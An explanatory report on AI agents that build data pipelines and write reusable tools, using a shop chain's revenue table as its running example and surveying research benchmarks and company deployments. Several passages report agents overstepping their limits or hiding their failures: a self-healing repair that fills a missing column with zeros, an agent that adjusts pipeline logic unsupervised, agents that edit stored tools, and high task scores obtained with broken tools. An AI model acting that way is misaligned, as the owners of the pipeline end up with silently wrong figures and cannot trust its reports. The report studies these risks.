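# AI agents that build their own data pipelines and tools: reliability, oversight and the role of human experts

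## What a data pipeline is and how an agent builds one

A data pipeline is software that collects data from its sources, reshapes it and delivers it to a table, a report or a model, usually repeatedly. For example, the sales figures a manager sees each morning typically come from a pipeline. Data engineers have mostly built pipelines by hand, which is slow. *ELT-Bench* (Jin, Zhu and Kang, 2025) cites estimates that this work takes up over 60% of engineers' time on data-warehousing projects, though some of the studies behind that figure date from the 1990s.

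Language models can now do part of this work. A data agent is a language model that plans, writes and runs code on data in a loop, reading the results of each step. In *Data Agent*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) list what such a system needs around the model: a way to take in the data and the task, planning, access to tools, memory, and a way to improve from its own results. They argue that older systems depended on human experts to arrange the steps of a pipeline and adapt them when the data or the task changed. An agent can also write a tool it lacks, such as a connector for an unusual cash register. A generated tool is software that an agent writes or adapts for a task and can call again later.

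In this report, the requester is someone who asks for a pipeline but cannot build or read one. The specialist is a data engineer, analyst or scientist who could build the pipeline by hand and judge it. People still disagree about how much of the specialist's work needs a specialist once the requester can get a working pipeline by typing a sentence.

### Four words from a shop manager

Suppose the requester manages a chain of four shops. Three use tills from Shopify, a company that sells software to retailers. The fourth, in Adelaide, uses tills from Square, a payments company. The manager wants a table that refreshes every morning, and types "daily revenue by store".

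The request is incomplete, partly because "revenue" has several meanings. Shopify's *Sales reports*, a help page for shop owners, defines three sales figures. For example, on Tuesday a shop might sell goods priced at $2,000, give $100 in discounts, take back $150 of goods bought the week before, and charge $175 in tax on what remains.

| Figure | How Shopify computes it | Tuesday |
| --- | --- | --- |
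| Gross sales | price × quantity, before discounts, returns, tax and shipping | $2,000 |
| Net sales | gross sales − discounts − returns | $1,750 |
| Total sales | net sales + tax, duties, shipping and fees | $1,925 |

None of these figures is the amount that reached the bank. Shopify counts pending and unpaid orders as sales. A $20 T-shirt counts as $20 even if the customer paid $5 of it with a gift card, and the earlier sale of the gift card isn't counted. Shopify also books a return on the day the shop processes it, so the $150 refund lowers this Tuesday's figure, but a manager who wants to know how well last week's promotion worked would want it subtracted from last week's.

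Test orders, which staff place to check that the checkout works, can also cause errors. According to Shopify's *Analytics discrepancies*, the sales reports leave them out, but the orders export, a file of the same shop's orders, includes them. A pipeline that starts from the export therefore overstates revenue unless someone filters them out. Cancelled orders are a bigger problem because Shopify's two help pages disagree on whether gross sales include them, so an agent that follows the documentation could calculate gross sales with or without them.

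The meaning of "daily" also depends on the time zone. In *Transaction time at UTC when terminals are set to Adelaide time*, a thread on Square's developer forum, a shop learns that Square's data interface returns times in UTC, the international reference time, which is about nine and a half hours behind Adelaide. A sale at 9:00 on Tuesday morning is therefore stamped 23:30 on Monday. Grouping sales by that date assigns everything the shop sells before 9:30 to the previous day. The weekly total hardly changes, so nobody who checks only that total will notice the error.

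Some sales are also recorded late. According to Shopify's *Offline payments*, a Shopify till that loses its internet connection saves card payments and syncs them after it reconnects. Square gives a shop 72 hours to reconnect before such payments expire. Tuesday's revenue can therefore still change on Friday, and a pipeline that computes it only once, on Wednesday morning, misses any payments that sync later.

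Before agents, a specialist settled all this by asking the manager or by already knowing how the firm counts. *ArrivalBench* (Kothari, 2026) uses almost the same example, in which a work ticket for a daily revenue summary doesn't mention records that arrive twice, because that knowledge "lives with the engineer, not in the specification". Some firms write part of this knowledge down in a semantic layer, a set of human-written definitions of business terms that software uses to build queries. An entry might define revenue as net sales excluding test orders, and a day as the shop's local day.

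Without such an entry, an agent has to ask or assume. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) reports that the company's agent asks clarifying questions and applies a default if no reply comes. For example, if a question about business growth gives no dates, the agent may use the last seven or 30 days. That default is fairly safe because the user can see the date range in the answer. The figure wouldn't show a default about test orders, so the manager would have to know to ask about it.

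### From the tills to a scheduled table

Once it is clear what the request means, the agent has to find the right data. OpenAI has about 70,000 datasets, and Xu and colleagues quote an employee there who spends "tons of time" working out how similar tables differ, such as whether they include logged-out users. The shop chain has the same problem on a smaller scale. Orders, payments and the orders export all look like possible sources of revenue data, and the list of shops may be in somebody's spreadsheet.

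From there, the usual order of work is extract, load, transform (ELT). The pipeline copies raw data out of its sources, loads it into a warehouse (a large database for analysis) and reshapes it there. The older order, extract, transform, load, reshaped the data before loading it. Jin and colleagues follow one ELT job, which builds a customer table for a retail database whose raw data sits in five kinds of source. The agent opens a file containing the addresses and passwords for the connections. It writes configuration code for Airbyte, a program that copies data between systems, naming each source and setting the warehouse as the destination. It applies that configuration, starts the copying jobs and waits for them to finish. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), a later audit of the same test, calls the results staging tables, which are copies of the source data in the warehouse that still need reshaping.

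The agent then writes the transformation, normally in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. For the shop manager, a first attempt might look like this:

```sql
SELECT store, DATE(sold_at) AS day, SUM(amount) AS revenue
FROM orders
GROUP BY store, DATE(sold_at);
```

The code adds up the amounts for each shop and date. It is tidy and will probably run, but it contains unmarked decisions about questions the manager left open. It takes the day from the timestamp, which gives the wrong date for early sales in Adelaide. It treats the "amount" column as revenue and includes any test orders in the table.

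Jin and colleagues' agent starts with more guidance than the manager's would, because it receives a written description of every column in the finished table, including how to break ties. Agents in vendors' demonstrations can have the same advantage. *From weeks to minutes* (Wieczorek and Moueddene, 2026) presents a Google Cloud product that turned one prompt into scripts, transformations and three pipelines for predicting delivery times. Wieczorek and Moueddene say they wrote the detailed prompt specially for the post so that readers could repeat the result, and such a prompt can contain decisions that the manager's four-word request leaves out.

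Testing comes next, and two kinds of test need separate names. A snapshot test runs a pipeline once on a fixed copy of the data. A replay test runs the same pipeline again with the same records arriving late, twice or out of order. Replay tests look for idempotency, the property that processing the same record twice leaves the same result as processing it once. A pipeline without it can pass the snapshot test and count a $40 sale as $80 the first time a till sends it again. Firms can also set up gates, automatic checks that generated code must pass before anyone may keep or use it. (Vendors use the word more loosely: the "quality gate" in the Google demonstration compares predicted delivery times with actual ones while the system is running, and starts retraining if the error grows too large.)

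After that, a scheduler, a program that starts jobs at set times, runs the pipeline every night. The pipeline still needs maintenance because its sources change. IBM's *What is agentic AI data engineering?*, a vendor's explainer, quotes one of the company's product managers saying that a single renamed column in a source can cause hours of debugging. A person or an agent has to find the fault and change the code. Provenance, a record of which data and code produced a given number, helps. If the manager asks in November why the Adelaide figure for one Tuesday in August looks low, a specialist can use provenance to find the exact rows and version of the query that produced it.

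### The agent loop, and why "it ran" is weaker than "it is right"

An agent rarely gets all of this right on the first try. It plans a step, writes code, runs it, reads the error or the result, and revises. Kothari's experiment uses a simplified version of this loop. The agent submits one script. A test program runs it on a fixed set of data and returns either the database's error message or a list of differences from the correct table. The agent gets at most three turns, and the loop ends as soon as the script passes.

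The shop has no correct table to compare the output against; if it had one, the manager wouldn't need the pipeline. The agent can therefore only use error messages and odd-looking output to find its mistakes. Xu and colleagues describe their agent getting zero rows back from a query, tracing the problem to a bad join or filter, and trying again. But many mistakes produce neither an error message nor odd-looking output, so the agent has nothing to act on.

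A loud failure stops the run with an error, so someone notices, while a silent failure lets the run finish normally with a wrong result. If Square renames a column and the query still uses the old name, the database returns an error and the failure is loud. The failure is silent if the spreadsheet of shops lists Adelaide twice, under an old name and a new one, with the same shop number. Matching sales to shops by number then counts every Adelaide sale twice, so the job finishes on time but reports double the shop's actual revenue. Xu and colleagues list this kind of faulty match first among common errors that "silently invalidate results".

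Jin and colleagues recorded both kinds in agents' work. Some transformations never compiled because they referred to tables or columns that didn't exist. Others produced a table in the warehouse with faulty logic or missing columns, which they call semantic errors. In several runs, an agent started the same copying job more than once. Starting it three times can turn a source of 100 rows into a table of 300, even if all three jobs report success. They also describe agents that wrote the configuration first, opened the manual only after an error appeared, and then corrected only the field named in the error message. The configuration tool ignored fields it didn't recognise, so the remaining mistakes produced no error message and the pipeline failed later.

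So a successful run shows only that the database accepted the code and nothing crashed. The result is correct if it is the number the requester meant, computed from all the records that belong in it. The loop can't detect most errors in that number unless someone has supplied a correct answer or a test that checks for the fault.

The same limit applies to claims that a pipeline heals itself. *Think it, Run it* (Bâra, Dobrița and Oprea, 2026) describes a system of five agents that profile a dataset, interpret a plain-language goal, pick software components, assemble them into a pipeline and run it. When a run fails, the system's self-healing part interprets the error messages and swaps in another component. This is useful for repairing loud failures, but a repair meant only to get the job running can turn a loud failure into a silent one. For example, if a nightly job crashes because a column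 of refunds has disappeared, filling the column with zeros will stop the crash but overstate revenue from then on.

Silent failures also last longer. Kothari writes that a crash surfaces at once, while a wrong revenue summary comes to light a quarter later. In the meantime, other people build on it. According to Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Data Agents*, a basic difference between data agents and general-purpose ones is that a chatbot's mistake usually stays in one reply, while a mistake in a multi-stage pipeline can spread and grow downstream.

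### Answering a question and building the table

People use the term "data agent" for two different kinds of system. The first answers questions using tables that already exist. If the manager asks how much Adelaide took last Tuesday, and the chain has a good revenue table, the agent writes a query, runs it and reports a number. Researchers call the core of this task text-to-SQL. The second kind builds the software that produces the revenue table.

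Luo and colleagues complain that the shared name covers everything from simple query assistants to would-be autonomous "data scientists", which leaves it unclear who is responsible when something fails. Their own formal definition is deliberately broad. An agent 𝒜 takes a task 𝒯, raw data 𝒟, an environment ℰ of databases and other tools, and one or more language models ℳ, and returns an output 𝒪:

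𝒜: (𝒯, 𝒟, ℰ, ℳ) → 𝒪

Both agents fit the formula, but they differ in 𝒪. The query agent's 𝒪 is one answer to one person, who may well notice if it is absurd. The building agent's 𝒪 is code that runs every night after the conversation has ended, and its results reach people who never saw the request.

The query agent also relies on decisions that the building agent has to make. Xu and colleagues concluded from their own work that the true meaning of a table is in the code that produces it, because that code contains assumptions that don't appear in column names or past queries. Their agent queries tables that somebody else defined, so it searches the company's code to learn, for instance, whether a table covers only traffic from ChatGPT itself. When an agent writes the revenue pipeline, its code defines the table, and every later query about revenue, by a person or another agent, relies on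 that definition.

In practice, querying data and building pipelines overlap somewhat. OpenAI's users kept asking for the same analyses, so the company let them save these as reusable workflows, for weekly business reports among other things. A saved question that runs every Monday is close to being a pipeline. Still, an agent's good results at querying are weak evidence that it can build pipelines. A query agent doesn't have to handle a till that sends the same sale twice if the pipeline supplying its data has already removed the duplicate.

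### Three degrees of supervision

How much any of this matters depends on who checks the agent's work, and when. One option is to have a person approve each change before it takes effect. The Google demonstration works roughly this way. The agent writes the pipeline and a person clicks "commit" to deploy it. If the pipeline fails, the person clicks "Troubleshoot" to get a suggested fix. How much the approval helps depends on how well the person understands what they are approving. A specialist could look at the revenue query and ask about time zones, but the shop manager wouldn't understand the query she was approving.

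In some arrangements, the agent works without waiting for a person, who watches and can stop or redirect it. Users of OpenAI's agent, for example, can interrupt an analysis. Luo and colleagues place this arrangement at level 3 on a scale from 0, where people do everything, to 5, where they do nothing. At level 3 the agent designs and runs the pipeline while people review its plans and outcomes, whereas at level 2 people still design the pipeline and the agent carries out steps in it. They call the research systems that come near level 3 "Proto-L3", since most of them work in restricted settings with tools and data that people have selected.

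Under policy-only supervision, people set rules in advance about which data an agent may touch, what it may spend and which checks its code must pass, and the agent then works within those rules unwatched. This corresponds roughly to level 4 on the same scale. In IBM's example, a nightly job fails and the agent, instead of paging someone, retries the run, adds computing power and adjusts "the flow logic". Retrying is harmless if the pipeline is idempotent, but adjusting the logic can change how the firm computes its revenue when nobody is available to ask. IBM lists unexpected actions among the risks, and gives the example of an agent reprocessing huge volumes of data during business hours. The dangerous case for the shop chain is harder to notice, because the agent is free to fill a missing refunds column with zeros unless somebody has already written a rule that the missing column must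 stop the job.

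## How agents make their own tools

Suppose the shop chain buys a fifth shop, and no standard copying program supports its tills. Someone has to write a connector before that shop's sales can reach the warehouse. If the agent writes it, the chain has two pieces of generated software, the revenue pipeline and the connector that feeds it. An error in the connector will affect every figure computed from that shop's sales.

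### What prompts an agent to make a tool

An agent usually makes a tool when its current task requires one. It searches its existing tools, and if it finds nothing suitable or the closest match returns an error, it writes a new one. In their survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) contrast this with agents that explore on their own and collect tools before any task requires them. A tool made on demand can be tested on at least one real task, but it may not be useful for much else.

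The agent can write the tool from scratch, wrap existing code, or reuse a tool it kept from earlier work. Wrapping means installing someone else's program and writing a short function that calls it. For the new tills, the agent could write a connector from the manufacturer's documentation, adapt one that someone else has published, or reuse one it wrote for another shop.

Success in writing a tool from scratch depends most on how well the agent understands the requirement. *Tool-Genesis* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can build tools from abstract requirements, with no specification of what each tool should accept and return. Even the best models struggled to produce a precise interface or working code in a single attempt. An agent that can run its code and try again has an easier job, but only if it can recognise a wrong result.

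A fuller specification helps with both problems. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) describes turning written operating procedures into tools and checking the tools against labelled production cases (real cases with known answers). It also stresses the importance of a good specification. The shop manager has only a four-word specification and no labelled cases to check a tool against.

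### From a repository to a callable tool

According to *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* (Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues, 2025), agents that write everything from scratch produce simple, narrow tools, which are little use for complex scientific work. The paper's system, ToolMaker, turns code that researchers have published alongside their papers into tools. The user supplies a one-sentence description of the task, the address of the code repository and a list of the inputs with an example value for each, but not the right answer for the example.

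ToolMaker first installs the code. An agent starts with a clean container, an isolated software environment that runs the same way on different machines. It downloads the repository, reads the documentation and installs whatever the code depends on, including trained models and datasets. ToolMaker records every command that changes the container, which gives it a recipe for rebuilding the installation later. (Installing a stranger's code is also a security risk, and the container limits what that code can reach.)

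To write the tool, an agent explores the installed code, and the language model drafts a plan and a Python function that performs the task. ToolMaker runs the function on the example inputs, and the model judges whether the result looks plausible and checks for signs of an error. If the model rejects the result, an agent inspects the files left by the failed run, diagnoses the fault and plans a fix. The model rewrites the function and summarises the attempt, and ToolMaker runs the new version on a restored clean installation. Once the model accepts a result, ToolMaker returns the container recipe and the function, which other agents can call.

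ToolMaker can use this loop to discover steps that nobody mentioned. In one task, the tool had to train a model to predict a biomarker from images of tissue, using a published program called STAMP. ToolMaker worked out that the tool had to extract features from the images before training the model. It needed nine rounds of correction and $2.27 in model charges to produce a tool that passed all its tests.

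Wölflein and colleagues tested ToolMaker on 15 tasks, most of them medical. They held back 42 further sets of inputs and wrote 124 unit tests, which automatically check things like the type, range and accuracy of the results. A tool counted as correct only if it passed every test. ToolMaker got 12 right (80%), while OpenHands, a general software engineering agent that they adapted to the job, got three. ToolMaker's tools cost $0.94 each on average and OpenHands' cost $0.15. Adding a summary of the scientific paper lowered ToolMaker's cost to $0.71, with 11 of 15 tools correct.

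These 2025 results come from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and current models would probably do better. However, Wölflein and colleagues included only repositories they had managed to install and use themselves, so every task was known to be possible. Someone who picks a repository from a search page doesn't know whether it can be made to work.

A better model could easily repeat one of the failures. The tool had to predict from a protein's sequence which parts of the protein touch. It passed 13 of its 15 tests but failed on a sequence containing a mask token, a placeholder for part of the sequence, because the example hadn't included one. The loop had stopped after one round of correction because the only result available to it looked fine. When Wölflein and colleagues added a mask token to the example and ran ToolMaker again, the new tool passed every test. The same problem could arise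 with the new tills if the example came from a day without refunds. The connector could get every refund wrong and still produce a plausible total for that day, and the manager would have to know that refunds are a special case to choose a better example.

### What "runnable" shows

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) automated the installation half of this work on a much larger scale in *DEPLOY-MASTER*. Their system searched for scientific and engineering software, collected more than 500,000 public repositories and kept the 52,550 that looked like executable tools. It then tried to install each one in a container.

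In early experiments, one model wrote the installation recipe mainly from the documentation, which was often out of date or didn't match the code, and only 50–60% of the builds worked. Wang and colleagues added a second model that checks the recipe against the repository and proposes corrections, and the two models revise it until it settles. The final system made 52,550 build attempts in one day, and 50,112 (95.36%) succeeded. The team reported these figures itself, and most of its members work at DP Technology, whose platform hosts the tools.

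A build counts as a success if one minimal command runs the tool's main entry point without manual help. This shows that the tool's dependencies are available in compatible versions and that the program starts. The result is useful because researchers can spend days or weeks getting that far by hand.

Passing the check shows very little about whether a tool gives correct answers. Wang and colleagues note that their check doesn't define standard inputs and outputs, which other software would need to use or verify a tool. A published connector for the new tills could pass even if it leaves out refunds, or if it reports amounts in cents and the pipeline reads them as dollars. In ToolMaker's much smaller evaluation, all 15 installations worked, but three of the 15 tools still failed at least one test of their results.

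### Four stages and a growing toolset

El Agente Forjador ("the forging agent") writes tools from scratch and keeps them for later tasks. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *EL AGENTE FORJADOR*, built it for quantum chemistry, which includes computing the properties of molecules, and for quantum dynamics, which concerns how quantum systems change over time. It runs on general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and each task goes through four stages:

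1. In tool analysis, an agent breaks the task into steps and reads the stored tools to see which steps they cover. For each gap it specifies a new tool: its name, its purpose, the software to build on, and its inputs and outputs. A check rejects one-off scripts that nobody is likely to reuse.
2. In tool generation, an agent reads the source code of the installed scientific software, so that it works from the version it will actually run. It writes the tool and some unit tests, and revises the tool until the tests pass. A separate agent then reviews it.
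3. In task execution, an agent writes scripts that combine the tools, tries them on two or three molecules or settings, runs the full job and writes a report.
4. In solution evaluation, another agent compares the report with the original task and looks for bugs or missing results. If it finds any, it sends the work back with a plan. After five rounds without success, the system marks the task as failed.

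The instructions for the second stage require a tool to raise an explicit error when something goes wrong, rather than return a default value or hide a warning. A connector that followed this rule would stop if the refunds column disappeared. The rule only helps with problems that the code can detect, so a connector built on a wrong interpretation of a column would not raise an error.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 24 tasks with five combinations of model and coding agent. Each combination attempted every task three times in each of three ways, for 1,080 runs in total. The scores give equal weight to the accuracy of the results and the soundness of the method.

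| Way of working | Quantum chemistry | Quantum dynamics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No stored or newly built toolset | 76.7% | 91.3% |
| New tools for every task | 81.5% | 91.5% |
| Toolset kept from earlier work | 85.8% | 93.2% |

Tools clearly helped in chemistry, where tasks have more steps and one mistake in method can spoil all the work that follows. They made little difference in dynamics. Kimi K2.5, the weakest model, gained most from reusing stored tools. Its chemistry score rose from 65.7% with its own tools to 82.2% with the stored ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 gained about one point and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost one. Opus 4.6 had built the stored tools, so Kimi K2.5 was using methods that a stronger model had already worked out.

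Reusing tools instead of making new ones for every task cut model charges by about 50% on average in chemistry and 67% in dynamics. Opus 4.6 took 15 minutes per dynamics task on average, down from 128. A firm gets these savings only after it has paid for the toolset, and making tools from scratch costs more than solving the task without any. Opus 4.6 also built the toolset while working through the same benchmark tasks, so the comparison is better evidence about repeating familiar work than about solving new problems. Much of a data pipeline's work is familiar, so the savings could still carry over to the shops.

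Zhang and colleagues list unreliable self-checking among the system's weaknesses, because a result can be numerically plausible and physically wrong. Comparison with a measurement can expose such errors, as it did in one of their demonstrations, a model of a rubidium atom as a quantum bit. The system made a new tool to compute the density of electrons at the nucleus, and the frequency derived from that density was nearly six million times the measured one. The tool had counted all the electrons, as its specification required, but the frequency depends on the outermost one. The agent caught the error because a measured value exists, and it used that value in the rest of the work.

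In the same task, a reused tool gave wrong results because the agent had mixed up the software's labels for the atom's two states. The agent found the mistake by comparing the output with an exact formula. A correct tool can still produce a wrong answer if the caller misunderstands its conventions. For example, a correct connector might return times in UTC to a pipeline that expects Adelaide time. If the new tills print an end-of-day total, the chain can use it as an independent check on the connector.

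### Throwing tools away or keeping them

Agents use most of the tools they make only once. *CUAWright* (2026) reports on GPT-5.6 Sol agents working through OSWorld 2, a test of computer tasks. The agents saved at least one code file in 84.8% of the tasks. They created 776 executable files, but only 192 (24.7%) appeared in more than one command. In one task, an agent looking for medical records among the files on a desktop wrote a tool that combined all the images into one and read them together, and nobody needs to maintain a tool like that afterwards.

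*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do office work better when they keep the tools they make. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 attempted two sets of tasks, 654 in total. In one arrangement, the agents wrote disposable code on a command line. In another, they also had a folder that persisted between tasks and instructions encouraging them to save reusable tools in it. The folder made no detectable difference to their scores, which were 1.6 points lower with it on one set and 0.2 points lower on the other, both within the margin of error.

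Of the 75 tools the agents created, they reused 42 in later tasks, and they used a script for extracting text from documents in 254 task runs. But reuse didn't make the work more reliable. On one set of tasks, 80.1% of GPT-5.5's calls to stored tools succeeded, compared with 86.2% of its new commands. Most of that gap came from calls that the tools rejected because GPT-5.5 had supplied the wrong inputs.

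This looks less favourable to reuse than the chemistry results, but Zhang and colleagues compared stored tools with building a tested toolset afresh for each task, whereas Mak and colleagues compared them with quick throwaway code. The tools also differ in how hard they are to replace. A strong model can rewrite a text extractor in moments, while a correct method for a difficult chemical calculation takes much longer to work out. A till connector is probably somewhere in between. Keeping the connector would also help the chain keep its figures consistent, because if two pipelines each have their own, one may subtract refunds and the other may not.

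Keeping a tool also spreads the time spent checking it over every pipeline that uses it. If a specialist needs two hours to check the connector, that may be hard to justify for one pipeline, but for 50 it averages 2.4 minutes each.

An undetected defect spreads in the same way. Suppose, purely for illustration, that any newly generated connector has a 5% chance of a hidden defect. If 50 pipelines each get a fresh one, an average of 2.5 will be wrong, and there is a 92% chance that at least one is. If all 50 share a single connector, the average is still 2.5, but now there is a 95% chance that none is wrong and a 5% chance that all of them are. So keeping a tool doesn't by itself reduce the expected number of wrong figures. It does so if someone uses the saving to check the tool properly. A shared defect may also be harder to notice, because separate connectors can disagree with one another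 and prompt someone to investigate, while 50 pipelines with the same fault will agree. (The contrast is weaker in practice, since one model may make the same mistake every time it writes a connector.)

Ren and colleagues also warn that unreliable tools can corrupt an agent's later work if it stores and reuses them. *Beyond Task Completion* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) measured how many kept tools were defective. Agents worked through sessions of 11 related tasks and could carry tools from one task to the next. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy then tested 222 of the kept tools on their intended jobs, usually with about 11 new inputs per tool, and 215 scored zero. The tests were passable, since hand-written reference tools got full marks on all of them. The automatic checks during the sessions had missed the defects because they covered only the answers to the tasks, not the tools.

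That failure rate is much too high to apply to agents in general. The experiment used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that completed only about a third of the tasks whose answers could be checked. The tool-making methods were simplified versions of published ones, including an imitation of ToolMaker that had no repository to work from. The tools also crashed on roughly half of a set of deliberately awkward inputs, so some of their failures would have been obvious in real use. However, in a separate trial with a larger model, Claude Sonnet, one session scored 95% on its tasks while relying on a decoding tool that failed on every new input. An agent can therefore score well on its tasks with a broken tool, although one session isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

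Kaliyev and Maryanskyy recommend saving the source code of every generated tool and rerunning hidden tests on it before each release. Other systems, including one for astrophysics, check each tool before adding it to their collection. These checks need correct answers that don't come from the agent's own examples. For the connector, a specialist could choose a few days' sales that include refunds, late payments and a change of time zone, and work out the right totals by hand.

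Stored tools can also change after someone has checked them. El Agente Forjador lets an agent edit any stored tool in the middle of a task, which Zhang and colleagues present as a way for the toolset to repair itself. Agents using Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro edited or created tool files in over 40% of rounds when they started without a toolset, but they rarely made edits when they had the toolset built by Opus 4.6. For the shops, an edit that corrects refunds at the new branch could change the figures in every other pipeline that uses the same connector. Provenance records would have to include which version of the connector produced each number, and someone would need to repeat the specialist's check after the edit.

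## The case for letting users ask the agent directly

Supporters of letting requesters use an agent directly point out that a specialist who checks every generated connector, and rechecks it after each edit, can serve only a limited number of managers. They argue that requests wait weeks, that the person asking knows the question best, and that many questions never reach a specialist. They also expect models to improve so quickly that some of today's safeguards will soon be unnecessary.

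### Requests that never become tickets

In many firms, a person who needs data submits a ticket, a written request that joins the data team's queue. IBM's *How agentic AI integration ends the wait for a trusted dataset* reports that the wait is typically one to four weeks and that the dataset often no longer matches the original question when it arrives. According to IBM, engineers handle more than 90% of incoming data work and spend nearly half of that time maintaining existing pipelines. IBM gives no source for these figures, and one of its product marketing managers wrote the article to promote an IBM product.

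IBM proposes that business users ask an agent for data directly instead of filing a ticket. In its example, a user types "Summarize monthly operating expenses by department". The agent works out what the user means, finds the data, builds the pipeline, checks it against the firm's data policies and delivers a dataset in under three minutes. Engineers would set the standards that agents have to meet instead of handling individual requests.

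IBM offers this as a technology preview, in which the user who made the request reviews the agent's plan and approves it before anything runs. That user may not be able to judge the plan. IBM's own maintenance figure also raises a problem, because every pipeline the agent builds will need maintenance.

A firm could instead give the agent to its specialists to clear requests faster. A textbook queueing model shows when that would be enough. Suppose requests arrive at random, λ per week on average, and the team handles them one at a time and can finish μ per week on average, with random variation in how long each takes. The average time from request to delivery is then 1/(μ − λ) weeks. A team that can finish 20 requests a week and receives 19 has an average delivery time of one week. If agents double its capacity to 40, the average falls to 1/21 of a week, or about two working hours. But if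 the faster service attracts new requests and the team starts receiving 39 a week, the average returns to one week. The argument for letting users ask the agent directly is therefore much stronger if people have many questions they currently don't ask.

### Questions that nobody asks

Several companies say their agents answer questions that would otherwise have gone unanswered. Beynon (2026), in *An AI analyst that reads Linear, Slack, and GitHub*, writes that most questions at her software company, Augment Code, were too small to be worth putting in a queue, so people never asked them. Pinecone, which sells software for AI agents, similarly says that its own staff made decisions based on old numbers or gut feeling. Emma Tang, OpenAI's head of data infrastructure, told VentureBeat that her team estimates the company's agent saves two to four hours per query, but that the larger benefit is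 analysis people couldn't have done before, however much time they had.

All of this evidence comes from companies that sell AI products, and nobody can count unasked questions, but the claim is still plausible. The shop manager might wonder whether the Adelaide shop could open at ten instead of nine. Hourly sales would help her decide, but she is unlikely to file a ticket and wait two weeks for them. However, her question needs only one query, and she may never ask it again. Unasked questions are therefore a better argument for letting people query data than for letting them build pipelines that run every night.

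The manager also knows why she needs the figure, whether to judge a promotion or to check that the chain can pay its rent, and a ticket might leave that out. If an agent responds in minutes, she can see that the first version includes shipping and ask for another. With a two-week queue, each correction could take another two weeks. In Xu's talk *AI Agents to Make Sense of Data at OpenAI*, one employee's conversation with the company's agent runs to 56 replies. However quickly the agent responds, though, the manager can correct only the mistakes she notices.

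### OpenAI's in-house agent

OpenAI lets its staff ask an agent directly on a large scale. Xu reports that it previously took three code searches, two meetings and five Slack threads to find out how many ChatGPT Pro users there were in Italy for a business lead. Now an employee can type the question into Slack and get an answer along with the agent's reasoning.

The agent ran on GPT-5.2 when Xu and colleagues described it in January 2026. They attribute much of its accuracy to six layers of context:

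1. Table usage covers column names and types, which tables feed which others, and the queries people have run before.
2. Human annotations are experts' descriptions of what tables and columns mean, including known problems.
3. Code-derived descriptions come from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which reads the code behind each table.
4. Institutional knowledge comes from Slack and company documents, which contain metric definitions and news of launches and outages.
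5. Memory holds corrections from earlier conversations, for one user or for everyone.
6. Live queries let the agent inspect a table when the stored information is missing or out of date.

When somebody asked why usage of one feature had dipped in December, the fourth layer helped the agent trace the dip to a logging fault that had undercounted usage since November. Xu shows that without enough context, the agent reported 5 million ChatGPT users when there were 800 million. For the shop chain, one note that Square's times are in UTC would prevent the error with Adelaide's dates, but somebody has to know about the time zone and write the note.

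The agent can retry a query when the result looks odd, but Tang told VentureBeat that its biggest flaw is overconfidence, because it tends to choose a table and start the analysis too soon. Her team now instructs it to compare more tables first, which has improved the results.

The team tests the agent on a set of questions about important metrics, each with a "golden" query that a person wrote. The test system runs the agent's query and the golden one, and a language model compares the code and the results, allowing for harmless differences such as an extra column. The team runs these tests continuously during development to catch changes that make the agent worse. The tests are less informative about unusual questions, which have no golden query.

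The agent can read only what the person asking may read. If someone lacks access to a table, the agent either tells them or uses other data they can access. This substitution could be risky if the other table defines revenue differently and the user doesn't notice. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the agent makes mistakes, which is why it lists its assumptions and links to the underlying results. They don't publish an accuracy rate, and Xu says only that the agent is "right most of the time".

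According to the post, OpenAI's data platform has over 3,500 users and 600 petabytes of data, but these figures don't measure use of the agent. VentureBeat reports that thousands of employees use the agent every day, and that two engineers built it in three months, with AI writing 70% of the code.

OpenAI's specialists no longer handle every question, but the agent depends on work they have already done, and those three months are a small part of it. According to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent* (2026), which draws on an interview with Tang, code in a single shared repository produces every table on the platform. Data engineers enforce naming conventions there and check for duplicate columns, and each table has an owner who describes it. When learning from past queries, the agent gives most weight to those behind popular dashboards, which data scientists usually wrote.

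The agent also doesn't build the kind of pipeline the shop manager wants. It produces answers, charts, reports and dashboards, but it can write data only to a temporary test area. OpenAI wipes that area periodically, and users can't share its contents. An agent with these limits couldn't create a revenue table for the whole chain to rely on.

OpenAI's staff do build lasting software with Codex, with less reassuring results. ByteByteGo reports that users now send code to the data platform faster than Tang's team can review it, and that some of them don't fully understand what their code does. Tang describes a faulty job for Flink, a program that processes streams of data, bringing down a cluster of machines. When her team asks the person responsible, they say that AI wrote the job and that they don't know how Flink works, and they ask the team to help fix it. The team plans to build agents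 that check such code before it runs. One anecdote can't establish how often this happens, but it shows how direct access can send work back to specialists.

### Anthropic and GitHub

*How Anthropic enables self-service data analytics with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models handle 95% of the company's business data queries, with about 95% accuracy overall. The agent reads "skills", written guides to which tables to use and how to use them. Without these guides, it answered at most 21% of test questions correctly.

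The guides also need constant upkeep. Accuracy on the tests fell from about 95% to about 65% in a month as the data changed and the guides went out of date. About 90% of changes to Anthropic's data models now come with a change to a guide. The team also tried having a language model define business metrics. Its definitions looked plausible but contained the same ambiguities the team wanted to remove, and the agent did worse with them than with a smaller set curated by people.

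At 95% accuracy, a manager who asks 20 questions a week gets one wrong answer on average, and she doesn't know which one. Anthropic says it has no robust solution for such silent failures, and it requires a person to approve anything that goes to the company's leadership. A follow-up, *Self-service data analytics in Slack* (Peng and Zhao, 2026), reports that the agent answered more than 75% of the questions in one data channel over a month, usually within a minute or two. It also warns that someone who receives a single number in Slack lacks the trend lines and related figures that would help them judge it.

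Peng and Zhao's examples include changes to shared software. In one, an employee asked the agent something anyone could have asked, whether a dashboard included a new category of usage. The agent found that it didn't and wrote a fix, which a data scientist reviewed and approved before the agent put it into use.

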